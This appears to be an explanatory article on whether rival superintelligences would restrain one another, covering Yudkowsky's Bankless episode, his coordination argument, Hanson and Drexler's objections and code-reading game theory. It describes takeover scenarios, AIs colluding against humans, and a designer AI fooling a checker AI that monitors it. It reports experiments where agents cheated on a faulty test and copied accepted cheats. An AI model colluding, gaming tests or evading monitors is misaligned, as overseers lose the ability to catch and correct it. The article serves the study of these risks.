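# Would competing AIs keep one another in check? The Bankless exchange and Yudkowsky's coordination reply

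## What was said on Bankless, and where the coordination reply comes from

In the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, the balance argument is the claim that many AIs with different goals would check one another and so protect humans. If the argument holds, people do not have to get the goals of every powerful AI right, because rivals would contain the ones that turned out badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American decision theorist and AI researcher, rejects the argument and has given two separate answers to it. On the podcast Bankless in February 2023, he said that nobody knows how to build a good AI and that the first very powerful one would kill everybody. In a June 2022 essay, he had written that superintelligent AIs would cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

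On the show, Yudkowsky used "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms any human, and humanity as a whole, at all cognitive tasks. He illustrated this with stock prices and chess. An ordinary investor who picks a stock at random cannot forecast its price better than the market does, and a human playing the chess engine Stockfish cannot find a better move than the engine's. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over humanity in every field. This definition compares AIs only with humans, so two superintelligences might be evenly matched, or one might be far ahead of the other, and much of the dispute depends on which is true. A multipolar world has several AIs, or groups of AIs, of comparable power, none of which can overrule the rest.

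An aligned AI has goals that lead it to do what its makers intend without harming people. Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. In a preamble to the edition of his essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found, he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that completed some vital engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. When he says that nobody can align a superintelligence, he means that nobody can meet even this standard.

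### The exchange on episode 159

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency and internet finance, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman. Its first episode on AI was *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, number 159, which came out on 20 February 2023 and runs for an hour and 38 minutes. The hosts had planned to start with ChatGPT and finish with how AI and cryptocurrency might intersect, but they dropped the last part. In the introduction, which the hosts recorded afterwards, Adams says the conversation shook him and left him wanting to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims.

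Before Adams asked about good AIs, Yudkowsky had described the catastrophe he expects. In the *Full Transcript* of the episode, it starts in a research laboratory, where an AI crosses a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. Each improvement then makes further improvement easier, and the AI gains an immense technological lead. Without revealing itself, it orders proteins by email, pays some unwitting person to mix them, and then builds microscopic machines that multiply in the open air and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky had also argued that developers have no method for choosing what such an AI ends up wanting. He used the modest example of telling an AI to copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. He thinks nobody has the technology to give that instruction safely.

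About an hour in, Adams said the ten-year-old in him wanted to ask some questions. If people create an unaligned, "bad" AI, why couldn't they also create "a whole bunch of good AIs" to fight it? Couldn't aligned AIs act as a "counterbalance" to evil ones?

Yudkowsky answered, "Nobody knows how to create any good AIs at all." He said the first very powerful AI is evil and kills everybody before anybody learns how to make it good. He rejected the scenario in which the world has 20 good AIs and then somebody finally builds an evil one. The show later chose this answer as the source of the artwork for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), a digital collectible in an edition of 100. The collectible's description places the answer between 59:32 and 59:51 of the recording.

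Yudkowsky adopted Adams's word "evil" for his answer. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but would want something unrelated to them and could use their atoms.

This answer is the first-mover reply. It claims that nobody yet knows how to build an aligned AI, and that the first very powerful AI will be unaligned and will win before anybody learns. The first claim alone would not defeat Adams's proposal. Yudkowsky said on the same show that people could work out alignment in 50 years if they had unlimited retries. They could then build their good AIs and send them into battle. On his account, they can't do this because the first failure is fatal.

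The first-mover reply allows for competing laboratories. In a follow-up question-and-answer session with listeners, Yudkowsky spoke of a competitor whose AI might destroy the world two weeks after the first project had safely built its own. In his 2022 essay he supposed that, two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. So he expects rival projects, perhaps close behind the leader, and the reply works only if a lead of weeks or months, perhaps a year or two, is enough for the leading AI to make sure no rival can challenge it.

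Adams did not press the point. He restated the answer, that no one knows how to make a friendly AI, and then asked why everyone building AI could not just agree to be very careful. He called this a coordination problem, and Yudkowsky replied that it is a lot harder than controlling nuclear weapons. In this part of the episode, "coordination" means coordination among people: laboratories, politicians, the United States and China.

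The coordination reply, that several superintelligences would cooperate with one another against humanity or without it, does not appear in the published transcript of the episode and the follow-up session. Yudkowsky comes closest in the follow-up session, when Adams asks whether people could get an almost superintelligent AI to solve alignment for them. In reply, Yudkowsky imagines a being called Omega that arrives from a distant cluster of galaxies and pays the local superintelligence to give humans a correct answer. A little later, he says that alignment researchers have to worry about, among other things, distant superintelligences that might try to manipulate an AI. Both passages concern dealings between superintelligences, but neither describes rivals on Earth reaching an agreement that leaves humans out.

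The transcript is lightly edited. Its editor said in a comment under *Transcript*, an earlier posting of the follow-up session, that the 15 minutes missing from the start were promotion and housekeeping for Bankless. Bankless also released *DEBRIEF* (2023), a 31-minute recording, on 21 February. In the show's debriefs, the two hosts discuss an episode between themselves.

### Points 34 and 35 of "AGI Ruin"

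The coordination reply is eight months older than the podcast. It comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which he posted on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, the community blog he founded. The essay is a numbered list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a very wide range of tasks, to kill everyone. The reply is in points 34 and 35, near the end, under the heading "Miscellaneous unworkable schemes".

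In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines a multipolar world of 20 superintelligences with different utility functions, plus humanity. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. He writes that this world has a natural and obvious equilibrium, in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is an arrangement that no party can gain by leaving on its own. He says humans are excluded because they cannot reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, and so cannot take part in the schemes superintelligences use to coordinate.

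In point 35, Yudkowsky writes that plans to play different AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably is. He adds that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. In his example, people ask one AI to design nanosystems (molecular-scale machines) and another to check the designs for danger. Unknown to them, the designer wants only staples and the checker wants only paperclips. The people feel safe because an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to help one that wants staples.

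The scheme then fails because the designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any agent that checks its designs, if the designs are approved. The designer does not know what the checker wants and does not need to. The checker can verify that the commitment is real, so it approves a dangerous design and collects its half. The people cannot verify the commitment, and the offer does not include them. For readers who distrust such commitments, Yudkowsky gives a cruder version, in which the designer's blueprint contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between designer and checker. A superhuman checker can see this in the blueprint even though a human cannot.

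Yudkowsky asserts and illustrates these claims, but neither point 34, which is a single sentence, nor point 35 contains a model or a proof that superintelligences would reach the cooperative outcome. Point 35 also applies only to AIs that have learned to reason reliably about one another, so Yudkowsky leaves room for an earlier period in which people could usefully set one AI to watch another.

The outcome in point 34 also depends on all 20 superintelligences being unaligned, or close to it. Yudkowsky specifies only that their utility functions differ. If one of them cared about people, it would presumably bargain on their behalf, and humanity would have a share in the agreement without having to read the AIs' code. The essay and the podcast are easy to confuse because both use the number 20, but the 20 on the podcast were the good AIs that Yudkowsky said nobody could build.

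### Good AIs against bad ones, or simply many rivals

Adams's proposal requires at least one aligned AI, and preferably several, strong enough to fight. Yudkowsky's remark that nobody knows how to make one addresses this requirement directly. The coordination reply would have been a poor answer to Adams's question because it assumes that the superintelligences are indifferent to people.

The wider balance argument requires only that there be many rival AIs and that each has to reckon with the rest. Every one of them may be indifferent to human beings. Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to solve alignment first, which also means that half of the first-mover reply does not apply to it. A defender can concede that nobody knows how to create a good AI and still hope that the bad ones will hold each other back. To answer this version, Yudkowsky needs either the claim about timing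 or the coordination reply.

The wider version came up on the show two months later, in April 2023, in episode 167, *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*. The hosts presented it as the sequel to the Yudkowsky episode. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has argued with Yudkowsky about the future of AI since the late 2000s. He had not heard episode 159, so he described Yudkowsky's scenario as he understood it, in which a single AI improves itself until it is stronger than the rest of the world together. As an alternative, he described a society of many AIs that keep the peace with humans through the same legal institutions they need among themselves.

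About 52 minutes into the Bankless recording, one of the hosts concluded that people should hope for "a pluralistic world of many AIs", and added that Hanson thought such a world more likely anyway. "Of course, yes," Hanson replied. Adams's original question had involved good AIs, but by then they were no longer part of the discussion. In Hanson's scenario, the AIs' values drift away from human ones, and human safety depends on no single AI being in charge.

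### The premises of the balance argument

In its wider form, the balance argument has three premises:

1. There will be many AIs of comparable power.
2. These AIs will oppose one another.
3. Their opposition will protect humans.

Yudkowsky denies premise 1 with the first-mover reply. If the first very powerful AI kills everybody within days of becoming able to, no second AI of comparable power faces it. In Adams's version, premise 1 also includes the condition that some of the many AIs are aligned. Yudkowsky denies this too, saying that nobody knows how to create a good one.

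Point 35 is Yudkowsky's case against premise 2. The designer and the checker want different things, so a person who knew their goals would predict conflict. He argues that different goals do not lead to opposition when both sides can gain from a bargain and each can verify that the other will keep it.

The objection to premise 3 is in point 34. A balance among AIs restrains only how each AI treats those who can take part in the balance. According to Yudkowsky, humans can't take part, so the AIs may respect one another's shares and still have no reason to leave anything for people.

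The first-mover reply assumes that one AI is far ahead of all others, while the coordination reply grants that there are many evenly matched AIs. Yudkowsky can hold both without contradiction because they address different possible futures, so evidence against one need not weaken the other. Proof that several developers will reach superintelligence together would undercut the first-mover reply but not the coordination reply. The coordination reply would be damaged by proof that superintelligences could not trust one another, but that proof would not help against a single AI that had already won.

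## Whether there would be many comparable AIs, and any on the human side

A developer's small lead matters little if its rivals soon reach the same point. Yudkowsky expects the lead to grow, because an AI that can write the next AI speeds up its developer's research. Whether rivals stay comparable therefore depends on how fast progress accelerates once AIs do the research.

### How a small lead could become decisive

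A lead in time does not automatically become a large lead in power. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path three months apart, and the capability of each one's AI, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader stays about 19% ahead indefinitely. Now suppose the AIs take over more and more of the research, so the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on. Shortly before month 24, the leader has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level, while the rival, still three months behind, has reached about seven times. No real process could keep halving its doubling time forever, but the first-mover reply depends on something like this acceleration lasting long enough for the leader to act.

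Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects this kind of acceleration. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him, he thinks AIs able to complete month-long tasks could probably automate AI research, and the whole process could then speed up dramatically. He also thinks superintelligent AIs would at some point run short of ways to affect the physical world and would spend months building a robot economy, for instance by converting car factories. That would give rivals and governments more time to react than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI needs only mail-order proteins and a person to mix them.

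In the *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky uses the board game Go as his example of a sudden jump. Programs became competitive with professionals, and a year later they were beating the world champion. After another year, the Google laboratory DeepMind had a program, AlphaGo Zero, that taught itself without studying human games. Yudkowsky recalled a remark that it had been equal to a human player for about 30 minutes. None of these programs rewrote itself, and he expects one that could to improve even faster. If the first such AI improves too slowly to be dangerous, he thinks developers will build one that improves faster.

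Go is a favorable case for rapid progress, since a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. AI research needs experiments that take time and computing power. Go is therefore good evidence that a program can pass through the human range quickly at one task, but much weaker evidence about whether one developer would get far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky expects no aligned AI in time, and he bases this on evolution. Natural selection optimized humans only to spread their genes, yet people do not want that as such. They use condoms, and they prefer ice cream to the foods their tastes evolved for. He infers that training an AI on some measure of success will not give it the goal its makers intended. Hanson, who is less pessimistic, told Bankless that companies will design AIs to fill jobs that humans now do, so the AIs will resemble people far more than a random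 mind would. An AI lawyer, for example, has to talk to clients somewhat as a human lawyer does. But an AI could act like a lawyer without caring about its clients, and Hanson himself did not promise that the likeness would last.

Even a successful alignment project would not produce the balance that Adams had in mind. Yudkowsky thinks any workable technique would involve running an AI within careful limits, and that somebody else could copy the AI and remove them. A good AI would therefore have to stop anyone from building another a few weeks later, for example by turning the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, into Rubik's cubes. Neither his worst case, in which one bad AI wins, nor his best case, in which one good AI prevents any competitors, includes several good AIs.

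### OpenAI's founding argument for many AIs

The danger of copying explains why Yudkowsky criticized OpenAI so harshly during the episode. He recalled a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk attended, and his hope that powerful people had finally noticed the problem. The result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said the founders' answer was to put a summoning circle in every household.

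OpenAI's founders used a version of the balance argument to justify openness. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of their dinner discussions, in which they asked whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones. They chose many, because competing systems would provide checks and balances on each other. In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same sentence with the ending "as is possible safely", a qualification missing from the version on OpenAI's website.

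Musk and his co-chair, Sam Altman, defended the idea in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that month. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reproduced part of it in a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether giving the technology away would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and that together they contain the bad ones. In the same way, he thought, "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or a malicious person got control of it.

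This is close to what Adams proposed seven years later. But Altman infers the goodness of AIs from the goodness of people, which works only if each AI does what its user wants. Alexander objected to this step. He wrote that if anybody had usable control over the first superintelligence, that would already be better than people had a right to expect. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. Openness gives Dr. Amoral everything Dr. Good has learned, so the most careless developer sets the pace.

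Alexander allowed that the founders could be right if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it. There would then probably be many roughly equal AIs, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. The worry would be who owned them, and distributing them widely would be a sensible answer. If the transition took weeks, he thought, there would be little time between the first useful AI and when nobody controlled any of them.

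Musk still held to a form of the argument in July 2023, when he launched his own company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as not wanting "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". A new competitor makes it more likely that there will be several comparable AIs, but it does nothing to make any of them aligned. In a February 2023 blog post that Fortune also quoted, Altman had warned of both a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. Competition is a much better remedy for the second danger than for the first.

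### Hanson's case against a runaway leader

On episode 167, Hanson attacked the idea that one AI would escape its competitors. He thinks Yudkowsky's scenario needs many assumptions, most of them unlikely and all of them together very unlikely. In that scenario, an AI's owners ask it to improve itself, and it finds a way of doing so that beats all other AIs in the world put together. Most innovations are small, help with a narrow range of tasks and eventually run out, but this one is huge, helps with nearly everything and keeps working, perhaps until the system is ten billion times better. Meanwhile, the owners fail to notice, or misread what they see. The AI also has to turn from a tool into an agent with plans of its own, and its goals have to change radically.

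Hanson argued that the AI would have to improve faster than its competitors, and too fast for its owners to notice in time. Developers are already improving AIs, so a method that worked only at the usual rate would not make one system stand out. In Hanson's reading of the scenario, the AI is no stronger than its peers before the breakthrough. Owners who spot trouble at that stage can use "thousands of other AIs" against it.

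Adams told Hanson he thought Yudkowsky would cite humans as the precedent, since evolution produced an intelligence that came to dominate every other animal and to pursue ends that evolution never selected for. Hanson had expected this argument, and said that people who believe in a "foom", a sudden explosion of self-improvement, treat the rise of the human brain and of life itself as the only relevant comparisons and dismiss the last few centuries of technology. The disagreement depends on which precedents are relevant, and there is little data to settle that. Two or three events in the history of life are too few to establish a pattern, and the ordinary inventions on record include no machine that could itself invent things.

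Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't require everything on Hanson's list. A company trying to automate its own research would count rapid improvement as a success. Its owners only have to miss that the AI's goals are not the ones they intended, and Yudkowsky thinks this is easy to miss because nobody understands what goes on inside these systems. Many small steps at rising speed can also produce the same gap as one giant discovery, as in the example of the two laboratories. Hanson's point about competitors is harder to dismiss, since they would be automating their research too.

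His thousands of AIs do not have to be perfectly aligned, but people must be able to rely on them for this one job just after a similar system has gone wrong. If they all came from similar training, they might share that system's fault. The proposal is strongest when the systems differ and the owners ask for help early.

### Drexler's economy of services

Hanson borrowed part of his case from his old friend Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a route to superintelligent abilities without an all-purpose agent. If advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, AI will also speed up the parts of AI research that humans still do. Drexler therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that improvements in AI lead to further improvements, but he expects this to happen across an industry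 of tools and developers rather than within one system.

The products of this industry are services, such as translation, which is Drexler's example. A superintelligent translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. The task ends when the translation is finished and doesn't require a plan for the future of the world. Hanson gave the example of an AI that plans car routes. Making it superhuman at this does not make it likely to start thinking about its own survival.

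The first mover Yudkowsky fears would have to combine skill at building AIs, open-ended goals, and the means to act on them. Drexler's economy divides these among different systems. Some develop AI, others do particular jobs, and developers test the finished products before release. Because some services create new services, customers would gain little from an agent that rewrites itself. If somebody built one anyway, existing AI services would already match its abilities, and they would include security services that Drexler thinks could safely constrain it. The agent would therefore lack the advantage of being the first very powerful AI, on which the first-mover reply depends.

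This shows that superintelligent ability does not have to take the form of a single agent. Drexler's claim that there would be little reason to build such agents has held up less well. Developers now train large general models that can translate, write software and do research, and sell them as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Drexler himself warns that the services in his economy could make dangerous agents easier to build, and building them takes less work when the underlying model is more general.

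### The limits of evidence from today's AIs

Good behavior in today's models would be weak evidence that any superintelligence will be on the human side. Alexander argued that if AI goes quickly from far below human level to far above it, developers have little reason to expect that an early version they tested will stay stable as it becomes more capable. A superhuman AI has many more options than the system they tested.

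The race between developers is just as hard to extrapolate. Several companies are building advanced general models at once, which fits Hanson's expectation that one developer's improvements seldom leave its competitors far behind. But these models do not outperform all of humanity at every cognitive task, and Yudkowsky never claimed that the race would be uneven before the decisive threshold.

Better evidence would come from watching the gaps between developers as AIs take over more of the research. It would seriously weaken the first-mover reply if the gaps stayed small through a large acceleration, and Hanson's reply if one company's lead began to widen from month to month.

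Yudkowsky has since put the point more cautiously than he did on the podcast. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, they write that it is not obvious to them whether there will be several smarter-than-human AIs of comparable ability. They find it plausible that one AI will make a breakthrough and control the world. If there are several, they suggest that the AIs might build a joint successor that represents their combined goals, or even fuse their minds to avoid the losses from competing.

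## Whether advanced AIs could coordinate with one another

Suppose several superintelligences exist and none can overrule the rest. Each could gain from a deal but risks the others breaking it. People manage this risk with courts, reputations and the prospect of meeting again, but these offer little protection against an AI that might seize everything in one move. Yudkowsky's coordination reply relies instead on a superintelligence being able to check a promise by reading the code of the AI that makes it.

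### Programs that read each other

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

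Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Promising to cooperate does not help, because a player who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes the choice. One possible program is "cooperate only if the other program is the same as mine". If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to a program that defects, the programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player who switched gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so mutual cooperation is now stable. In 2004, the computer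 scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a stable outcome of a game in which players submit programs that can read one another.

According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), if a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two superintelligences from different laboratories would not be identical, so this rule would be a poor basis for deals between them.

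In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) made cooperation depend on proof instead of on the two programs being the same. Yudkowsky was one of the six authors. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, provided FairBot's rules of proof never prove anything false.

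When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious because each one's choice depends on the other's. They cannot decide by running each other's code, because each run would start another without end. The solution comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about formal systems of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if statement S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

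Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates", B for "the second FairBot cooperates", and □ for "there is a proof that". The argument then runs:

1. From the code of the two programs, □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof that both cooperate would also prove that each one does. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. The formal system can itself prove step 2, because it follows from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

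Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. They can do so even if they are written in different programming languages. A stricter program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also proves that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against a program that always cooperates, and so gets 5 where FairBot would get 3.

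The bargain in point 35 has the same form. The checker needs only a proof of what the designer will do and, like FairBot, does not use the other party's payoffs.

### What the proofs require

To cooperate by inspecting each other's code, each AI must be able to read the other's code and be sure that it is the code that will run. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. In their simulations, cooperation increased when the programs had more information about one another.

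Today's AIs are very hard to interpret. In the MIRI edition of his essay, Yudkowsky calls their contents "giant inscrutable matrices". His reply requires superintelligences to understand one another much better than people understand current systems. They might manage this by being better at interpreting AIs than people are, or by rebuilding themselves in a form that others can check.

Point 35 requires somewhat less than certainty, since it allows an AI to reason about what another's code probably is. The certainty needed depends on the stakes. Suppose the other side predicts a player's choice correctly with probability q, and cooperates only when it predicts cooperation. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating earns more once q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If a successful betrayal were worth 100 instead of 5, the prediction would have to be right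 more than 98% of the time, and if it won the whole universe, the prediction would have to be right almost always.

The programs also need enough computing power. A practical FairBot checks every proof up to some maximum length, and the result holds only if that length is large enough. Barasz and colleagues concede that such programs are often very far from efficient. The programs also need a shared standard of proof, but it can be fairly loose. Two FairBots can use different formal systems if both systems can prove everything in a common core that supports the argument.

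Even when all these conditions hold, the mathematics shows only that a cooperative outcome can be stable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its program alone. Superintelligences that can talk beforehand have an obvious reason to prefer payoffs of 3 each to 1 each. The choice is harder when many cooperative outcomes exist and each favors a different party.

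### Merging goals

AIs might avoid some of these difficulties by merging into one. In a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two corporations that want to cooperate. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

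Dai returned to the idea in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he proposed that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions. The simplest method is a weighted sum. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples could build a successor that values both. Nobody would have to enforce the agreement, because the successor itself would want to pursue the combined goal.

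The two AIs would still have to agree on how much weight their successor gives to each one's goals, and a careless choice could be ruinous for one of them. Suppose a ton of steel makes 1,000 paperclips or 2,000 staples, and the successor values each item equally. It will make only staples, so the paperclip AI will get no paperclips from the merger. Merging therefore helps AIs keep a bargain more than it helps them reach one. Today's AIs also have no separate utility function that could be copied out and added to another. Two AIs could still design a successor together, watch each other build it, and hand over their resources in stages, so that neither had to trust its reading of the other's code.

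Dai argues that if AIs can merge, they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This challenges Hanson, who expects AIs to depend on legal institutions that also protect people. Dai adds that an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly couldn't merge with one that they can't. The features that make an aligned AI safe might also make it a less attractive partner.

### Hanson's charge that coordination is assumed

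Hanson told Bankless that people who describe AI catastrophes often "just assume that AIs have none of that problem", meaning the problem of keeping the peace among rivals. To him, one of the most striking features of the world is how hard billions of people and millions of organizations find it to coordinate, and how elaborate their mechanisms for doing so must be. He made the same complaint about the single runaway AI, whose own parts people assume will never come into conflict as it grows.

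The charge is only partly justified. Yudkowsky's 2014 paper offers a mechanism and proves that it works in the prisoner's dilemma, but that game is far simpler than 20 superintelligences dividing a universe. It has two players, two possible moves, and a single cooperative outcome that is obviously fair. Other researchers have extended program equilibrium to games with many players, including some in which groups of defectors act together, but the players still know the rules and payoffs in advance.

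Even AIs with incompatible goals could both gain by dividing resources instead of fighting over them. Hanson's point about rivalry can be extended to the claim that such AIs would be mortal enemies, since every ton of steel made into staples is lost to paperclips. But fighting also uses up steel. Suppose two evenly matched AIs contest a prize worth 100, and a war would destroy so much that each could expect only 30 from it. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30, even if they hated each other or their goals were totally incompatible. An AI might still attack first if it doubted that the other would keep the peace, so the argument depends heavily on whether the AIs can check each other's promises.

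### How bargaining could fail

Many splits would leave both sides better off than war, but they disagree about which is best. Each would like to announce that it will accept no less than 60, leaving the other to choose between 40 and a war worth 30. If only one side commits, the other gives in. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 120 and they go to war, although an even split would have given each 50.

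In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how sophisticated agents could fall into this trap. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do. In his example, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Each defines bullying as demanding more than a fair split, but one calculates that split with the Nash bargaining solution and the other with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The first maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the second gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Because these rules often give slightly different answers, the AGIs end up in all-out war when they meet years later.

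Kokotajlo does not claim that this is the default outcome. He worries about it because anyone who can make firm promises can also make firm threats. A person who swears eternal revenge may relent, but an AI can rewrite its code so that it never will. Reading the other side's code helps an AI only if it does so before committing itself, but committing early is valuable because the other side will then have to adapt.

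An AI can discourage excessive demands without promising certain war. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose it considers 50 fair and faces a demand for 60. If it accepts with a probability slightly below two thirds, the side making the demand can expect slightly less than 50, so it would do better to ask for 50. Small disagreements about fairness also become much less dangerous. The AI can accept a demand for 52 about 91% of the time, which reduces the risk of war from certainty to about 9%. This works well against AIs that respond to incentives, but it doesn't help against one that has already committed to a high demand regardless of the consequences.

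The coordination reply has a real weakness, because bargaining between AIs could fail, but that possibility is not very reassuring. The balance argument depends on AIs restraining one another, and they would do that poorly by fighting a war that destroys much of what they are fighting over.

### Training and diversity

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a co-author of the 2014 paper on FairBot, raised a different objection in a June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin". He argued that Yudkowsky puts too much weight on the incentives of AIs. Training changes an AI by strengthening whatever behavior scored well, rather than offering it a reward and letting it decide whether to compete. If the score depends on beating another AI, training can select for systems that compete even when both would gain from a deal.

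This objection is compatible with the mathematics, since two AIs may be able to reach a cooperative equilibrium but have no disposition to look for it. But training selects for behavior during training, and an AI that understood its situation could compete then and make deals later. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest while people are still training the AIs and can still score their contests. Yudkowsky also allows for such a period but expects it to end.

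Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among many diverse systems is not the default. A secret bargain between two similar AIs needs only two willing parties, but among many systems with different designs, training and tasks, each additional participant has to recognize the offer, want its share and keep its side of the bargain. Some may want nothing that a bargain could supply. The translation service in Drexler's earlier work, for example, has no use for a share of the universe's resources, whereas Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences all have goals that more resources would serve. Proof-based cooperation weakens the argument from diversity of design, since FairBots with very different code can still cooperate, but it doesn't weaken the argument from limited goals.

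### Experiments on imitation and prices

Experiments with current AI agents show several kinds of joint behavior, most of which involve no agreement. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade the agent to cheat by writing code to fit the test, but allowed it to report the fault.

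In the main series, which used gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 also cheated. The results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

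Two of Vaid's comparisons suggest that the agents were imitating rather than cooperating. Agents cheated about as often when the cheating teammate recommended its method in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it did not (54 of 84). When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 still copied it, so most agents did not need a partner. No agent offered another anything in return. The experiments count against the hope that AIs will automatically resist one another's misconduct, but they are not evidence that AIs can make and verify a bargain.

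Pricing experiments come closer, because each seller's profit depends on what its rivals do. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing programs learning to keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose two shops each earn 50 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 90 for a day, but a price war would then leave both earning 20 a day. The shop that undercut would gain 40 once and lose 30 every day after that, so both shops may keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

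In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs could reach prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, work that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses. Fish and colleagues have since tested whether language models raise prices without being told to collude. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) also cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices in real markets. Rival AIs can therefore act against the interests of a third party, in this case the customers, without any secret agreement. But tacit collusion depends on the threat of a future price war. An AI that could eliminate its rival now would not face that threat, so the rival would need a stronger guarantee.

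### Language models that read each other's programs

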